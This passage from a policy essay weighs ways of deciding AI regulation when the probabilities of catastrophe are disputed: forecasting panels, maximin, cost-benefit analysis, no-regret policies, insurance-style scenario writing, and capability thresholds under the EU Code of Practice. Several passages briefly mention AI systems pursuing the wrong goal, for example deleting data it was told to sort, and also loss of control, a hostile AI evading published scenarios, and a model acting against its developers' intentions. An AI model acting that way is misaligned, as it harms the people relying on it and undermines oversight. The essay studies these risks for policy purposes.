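Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the panel. In that paper, Murphy and colleagues report, for example, that the median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030.

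Making a forecasting question precise, however, can turn it into a different question. Metaculus once showed a 96% probability, from more than 1,300 forecasters, that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as defined by performance in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak for the forecast to matter to policy. The 2022 tournament dealt with the problem of definition by having forecasters estimate the probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. That question is clear, but it concerns what one philosopher will say, much as EFSA's definition of a genotoxic substance concerns official test results.

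Some questions are both clear and close to what people fear. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Forecasters would still need a rule for what counts as "AI-driven", but courts and accident investigators settle similar questions of cause every year. The experts also thought the forecast had a fair chance of being resolved within a decade.

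A rule for deciding what counts can also produce an answer that seems wrong. The same experts gave a 50% probability that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. This clearly did not count, because the company had already released the models, but it would surely have interested an official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene.

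With enough questions like these, forecasters could test much of Carlsmith's chain, including how capable AI systems had become, whether companies used systems with known flaws, and whether the damage had reached some agreed sum. But they could not use such questions to test his 40% probability that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the permanent defeat of humanity. Someone who put that probability at 1% would get an overall probability of about 0.1% from the same evidence.

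## AI regulation when probabilities are disputed or missing

Legislators who have to vote on an AI bill cannot wait until forecasters agree whether the probability of catastrophe is nearer 0.01% or 20%. Suppose the bill would forbid companies to release their most capable models without a government licence. It would cost $5 billion in fees and delays, and it would halve the probability of an AI catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. If *p* is the probability without the bill, licensing prevents an expected loss of

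0.5 × *p* × $1,000 billion,

which is more than $5 billion whenever *p* is above 1%. At 0.01% the bill prevents an expected loss of only $50 million, and at 20% it prevents one of $100 billion. Several scholars have suggested how legislators could decide without first agreeing on *p*.

### Planning for the worst outcome

Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson would apply the rule when nobody can calculate a risk precisely, a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and regulation would reduce that risk, and thinks AI meets these conditions. Tokson supported SB 1047 in the article, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. The governor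 vetoed the bill later in the month the article was published.

Strictly applied, though, maximin rules out the licensing bill, because a catastrophe could still happen with licences in place, and the worst loss would then be $1,005 billion instead of $1,000 billion. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, raises a similar problem with pandemics. Many policies make a pandemic less likely but none eliminates the possibility, so officials cannot use maximin to choose among them. Tokson's condition that regulation should reduce the risk is sensible, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is with and without regulation, which maximin does not take into account.

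Maximin could favour a measure that removed the danger altogether, such as a permanent halt to AI research, even though a halt would forgo the most benefits. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. If a halt cost $100 trillion in lost growth and undiscovered cures, a regulator using maximin would choose it even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. A regulator comparing expected losses would choose it only if the chance were above 100/600, or about 17%.

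Gardiner would apply maximin only when decision-makers care little about the gains it gives up, among other conditions. These conditions would rule out the halt, but might allow a cheap safety requirement if it guaranteed an acceptable minimum. Tokson sets no such condition on gains, but concedes that regulation might be unjustified if officials estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh AI's harms. That estimate would require officials to compare two uncertain quantities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

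Tokson also answers Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no past cases help to predict extinction from AI. An estimator can split the question into parts that do have precedents and multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did. For example, computers already beat people at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

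The last precedent can be used to estimate a probability. Biologists often put the natural rate at about one extinction per million species a year. At a rate 100 to 1,000 times higher, a typical species has a 1–10% chance of dying out in a century. But humans live on every continent and can plan their own defence, so they are not a typical species, and an AI that had taken control might be more or less destructive than people have been. Tokson shows that there is evidence for each part of the question, which is enough to rebut the claim of "no basis at all". This does not show that the product of the parts is accurate enough to decide whether *p* is above 1%.

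Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave extinction or its equivalent a probability of at least 10%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on how the question was worded, which is at most a bare majority.

### Rough numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins rejects maximin and wants US agencies to use cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophes that nobody can quantify well. Under maximin, for example, a regulator would refuse a new drug that would save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger. Officials could apply precaution only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility, but the right threshold surely differs between a nuclear accident and an escaped pathogen. Officials would need probabilities to set it, and Phillips-Robins argues that they might as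 well use those probabilities to compare costs and benefits.

The main argument for using numerical probabilities is the behaviourists' point that officials cannot avoid choosing. An official who does nothing about AI is betting that regulation would do more harm than good. Phillips-Robins concludes that "deep uncertainty", in which no probabilities exist, is an incoherent idea for policymakers.

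This proves less than Phillips-Robins suggests. If legislators pass the licensing bill and accept the figures for its cost and effect, they have acted as if *p* were above 1%. Their vote is not evidence of whether they believe *p* is 2% or 20%, or that they had good grounds for either belief. But it does show that they need to judge whether *p* is above or below 1%. They can ask a panel that question, which is much easier to answer than what *p* is.

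A single figure for damage can mislead regulators as badly as a single probability. Many disasters have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve implies. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with share prices. The largest monthly rise in the main US index since 1871 was 50.3%, but it would have been about 16% if monthly changes had followed a bell curve.

Suppose that 90% of AI catastrophes would cost $1 trillion, 9% would cost $10 trillion and 1% would cause extinction, at Posner's $600 trillion. The average cost is then

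0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 600 = $7.8 trillion,

and more than three-quarters of it comes from the rarest case. The licensing bill would be worth its $5 billion if *p* were above about 0.13%, not 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, so that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

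For this reason Phillips-Robins treats the calculation as a starting point. An agency would also need a verbal argument that persuades people who distrust the numbers. For the licensing bill, it would have to explain what an inspector could find out about a model before release, and why a company would not release the model from another country instead. If it could not, the assumption that licences halve the danger would deserve little trust, whatever the value of *p*.

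### What became of the US guidance

Phillips-Robins wanted to add this advice to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for agencies comparing the costs and benefits of proposed rules. When the government drafted a revision in 2023, the Institute for Law & AI, which published the proposal, submitted comments asking that the guide cover catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future.

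The final version appeared in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies had to follow it for proposed rules from March 2024 and for most final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, in an order that aimed to cut ten rules for every new one, President Trump told the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

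E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reports that the revision had given more weight to the benefits of regulation. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, approved of the revocation.

The revision did this partly by counting future benefits more heavily. It told agencies to discount them by 2% a year for at least the first 30 years, whereas the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. This matters for catastrophes that may be decades away. A loss of $1 trillion in 30 years counts as $552 billion today at 2%, $412 billion at 3% and $131 billion at 7%. The licensing bill would then break even at a probability of 1.8%, 2.4% or 7.6%. Officials who agreed about the danger could therefore still disagree about the bill if they used different discount rates.

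The 2003 version still allows most of what Phillips-Robins wants. When an agency cannot quantify something important, the Circular recommends calculating how large the missing quantity would have to be for the rule to break even. The 1% figure for the licensing bill comes from this method. But the Circular covers only formal agency rules. Congress can pass an AI law, and a president can sign an executive order, without this analysis.

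### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this principle of risk management when they talk about AI. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already doing. Price sees no reason to choose between the two. He thinks people who dismiss the larger danger carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm.

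Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. Someone could accept both their position and Price's, because Price is discussing which dangers to take seriously and they are discussing when a government may limit people's freedom. Such a person could fund research on a danger that does not yet justify a ban.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers had warned the night before that rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. The engineers' judgement was far better than management's, although they had no long record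 of disasters to count. But they had designed the seals and seen damage on earlier flights, and nobody has that kind of experience with a superintelligent AI.

Price offers the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could cause human extinction. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. If it is a year of AI development, the limit allows a 1 in 100,000 probability of extinction over a century. If it is the release of one model, and companies release 1,000 a year, the limit allows a probability of about 1% over the same period.

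On either reading, most of the disputed estimates are high enough to warrant attention. Even the 0.01% that Narayanan and Kapoor think may be right is a thousand times one in 10 million. To dismiss the danger by Price's standard, they would need an argument with almost no chance of being wrong, and few arguments about a new technology are that reliable.

If even a small probability makes a risk worth attention, it can also be used to justify action. Using Posner's $600 trillion figure for the cost of extinction, a licensing bill that halved the probability of extinction would be worth more than $5 billion if that probability started above about 1 in 60,000. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They warn that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify draconian measures such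 as stopping AI development, and that no method supports the 1% estimate.

Price considers a related objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming it might destroy the world. He replies that officials should look at the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that in the case of AI the probabilities experts give are very far from tiny.

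The second part answers the objection as long as the experts' figures deserve some trust. A critic who thinks they are worthless can still say that the alarm about AI rests on nothing better than a mugger's word. The first part also needs care, because experts on machine learning are not necessarily experts on how societies respond to a powerful new technology.

Phillips-Robins gives a further reason why huge claimed harms need not dominate every decision. The more extraordinary a claim, the more likely it is that something has gone wrong in making it. Suppose a reader gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a claim that some project will kill a million people, and a 1 in 20,000 chance to a similar claim about ten million. The expected deaths are 1,000 for the smaller claim and 500 for the larger, so the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating. This works only if the reader's probability falls by a larger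 factor than the claimed harm rises, which probability theory does not guarantee.

Nor can officials simply refuse to consider small chances. Most people would rather have a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives than save one life for certain. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more. Phillips-Robins points out that if they keep making such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of saving a huge number. They must either accept that gamble or stop trading at some point, and no stopping point seems right.

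With stakes this large, whether regulation reduces the danger at all can matter more than the exact value of *p*. Suppose the probability of extinction is 0.01%. Licensing would prevent an expected loss of $30 billion if it halved that probability, but would add the same amount if it raised the probability by half. Price's principle applies equally to both possibilities, so a small chance that a safety law will cause the disaster is also too serious to ignore.

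### Policies that help at any probability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that society will absorb over decades. But they expect experts to go on disagreeing about this, so they look for measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their view turned out to be wrong.

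Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that officials can find such measures by compromising between opposing views. People who fear a superintelligent AI want a few closely watched companies to control the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or attack others, and about power concentrating in those few companies. Licences and bans on open models, which anyone can download and modify, might reduce the risk from superintelligence but worsen the risks that worry Narayanan and Kapoor. Spreading AI widely would reduce their risks but worsen the risk from superintelligence.

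Other measures, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies, avoid this conflict. Governments could fund research on AI risks, require developers to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, build early warning systems, and help the people who defend computer networks adopt AI.

Suppose a package of them costs $1 billion, saves $2 billion by preventing ordinary computer crime, and also prevents one in ten $1 trillion AI catastrophes. Its net benefit can be compared with that of the licensing bill.

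| Probability of catastrophe | Package | Licensing bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.01 billion | −$4.95 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $21 billion | $95 billion |

The package is worth having in every row, so legislators can pass it without settling their argument. None of the other approaches offers this advantage. But at 20%, the package alone gives up $74 billion that licensing would have gained. An early commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay raised this problem, asking whether officials who want policies to do some good when the risk is negligible should also check that those policies are good enough when it is high.

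Legislators can pass both the package and licensing. The package would reduce the danger by a tenth, leaving slightly less for licensing to prevent, so the break-even probability for licensing would rise from 1% to 1.1%. That change is small, so legislators would still have to judge whether *p* is above or below about 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the assumption that licensing halves the danger. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licences, and that a system that relies on a few companies can fail all at once. If a legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that licensing halves the probability of catastrophe and a 30% chance that it raises it by half, the expected reduction is 0.7 × 50% − 0.3 × 50% = 20%. The bill is then worth passing only if *p* is at least 2.5%. If the two chances were equal, the expected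 reduction would be zero and the bill would not be worth passing at any *p*.

They think licensing fails because it would do harm if its main assumption were wrong, but their own programme does not entirely meet that standard either. They also recommend promoting open models and wide access to AI, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise officials to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so officials might discover their mistake too late.

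Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept some precaution but ask for a stronger justification when a government acts on harm that has not yet happened, when it restricts companies instead of the people who would misuse their products, and when it bypasses the usual legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, and it needs a stronger one still if a less restrictive alternative would work.

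Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mostly from computing. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and later gave up most of the limits. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders use them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were painful and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

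These cases support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and repair the damage afterwards. The cases are much weaker evidence about losing control of an AI, because no one has had to recover from that. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested little in resilience so far. A country that rejects licensing in favour of better defences will have neither unless its legislature funds the defences.

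### Writing the scenario before estimating its probability

All these approaches assume that officials know roughly which catastrophe they are trying to prevent. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that officials don't know this about the most advanced AI. An assessor of a new medicine may not know how likely liver damage is, but doctors know what liver damage looks like. Many of the harms AI could do have never happened, and nobody has thought of them yet, so assessors cannot list the outcomes that would need probabilities. Stirling calls this condition ignorance. Carpenter and colleagues think that analysts can still make useful estimates in it.

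Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. It describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the quantity of radioactive caesium it contains and the direction of the wind, and asks each insurer what it would have to pay out. No such attack has ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar routine for AI:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
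2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events into one estimate of expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

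The fourth step adds up the expected annual losses from real and imagined incidents. Suppose real AI incidents happen twice a year and cost $100 million each, or $200 million a year. The underwriters estimate that one imagined event, an attack on a power grid, would happen once in 200 years and cost $20 billion. They estimate that a second imagined event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. Each adds $100 million a year, so the total is $400 million. An analyst who looked only at past incidents would have reported half of that. An analyst who also thought casually about imagined events, and came up with only a quarter of the losses from them, would have reported $250 million.

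Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to restrain both panic and complacency. If a writer produces a terrifying story, the underwriters can still judge that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues stress that regulators should not impose the strictest rules just because someone has imagined a way the world could end.

The stories may be more useful than the figures, because a good story includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Officials reading it can ask who would notice the suspicious requests to the AI or the missing laboratory supplies. They can act on the answers without agreeing on a probability, so this part of the method suits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach well.

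The probabilities are harder to defend. In its exercise, the Treasury mainly asks insurers for losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover near that corner in Atlanta. The exercise is therefore a weak precedent for estimating the frequency of an event that has never happened. Underwriters learn to set frequencies from past claims, which don't exist for such an event.

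Detailed scenarios create another difficulty. The chance that a terrorist will attack particular subway lines on a particular February morning is practically zero. Officials want to know about all similar attacks, and the underwriters must decide which attacks count as similar. One underwriter might count only nerve-agent attacks on subways, while another might count every attack in which AI supplied the expertise. Their estimated frequencies could differ a thousandfold even if they held the same beliefs about the world. Carpenter and colleagues do not specify how much of a scenario's detail should matter for the estimate.

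The method answers part of the ignorance objection. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined, much as splitting the catch-all branch helped people remember why cars fail to start. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out everything still unimagined, and warn that an analyst who has speculated a lot may underestimate what remains. They also expect AI to keep creating new kinds of danger, and note that a hostile AI might read the published stories and choose something not in them.

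Agencies could at least estimate how quickly their writers are running out of ideas. If 100 teams each wrote one story independently and 30 of the stories resembled no other team's, a standard statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good would give about a 30% chance that the next team would write something new. If only two were unique, the chance would be about 2%. Officials would learn how much the writers had left to imagine, but not how harmful or likely it was. A low estimate also wouldn't rule out harms that none of the teams could foresee. In 1935, a hundred teams of chemists could all have written about poisoning and fire, and none about the ozone layer.

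### What current rules ask companies to estimate

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which sounds close to EFSA's approach. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the details and helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including attacks with biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

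But companies that sign the Code need not give a number. The Code accepts a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". EFSA's assessors may also use "unlikely", but they must print 10–33% beside it, while companies that sign the Code need not say what range they mean.

Under the Code, a company decides whether a risk is acceptable mainly by what its model can do. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin for errors in its tests. Companies had developed this approach themselves. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has "high" and "critical" thresholds. A model is "high" in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability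 levels" in a similar way. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards.

Thresholds have a practical advantage over a p(doom). Testers can find out within weeks whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task, so the question is well-defined by EFSA's standard, and two companies that disagree about extinction can agree on the result. But someone still has to decide where to set the threshold, and that depends on how likely a model with the capability is to cause a disaster. The threshold therefore relies on an implicit probability, as EFSA's routine procedures do. Toxicologists can check their usual safety factor of 100 against data on differences between species and between people, but AI companies have no comparable record for checking their thresholds.

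Anthropic has begun to add overall judgements of risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. That month it also assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, and called that risk very low but not negligible. The report sets out its evidence and reasoning at length, as EFSA would want. But it gives no probability range for "very low", and EFSA tells its assessors to avoid the word "negligible".

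Under the Code, an AI company also makes both of the judgements that EU food law divides between assessors and decision-makers. It estimates the risk from its own model, sets the criteria for accepting that risk and decides whether to go ahead. The Commission's AI Office can then question the result, but if the company describes a catastrophe as "unlikely", officials cannot tell from that word whether it has accepted a probability of 0.01% or 20%.
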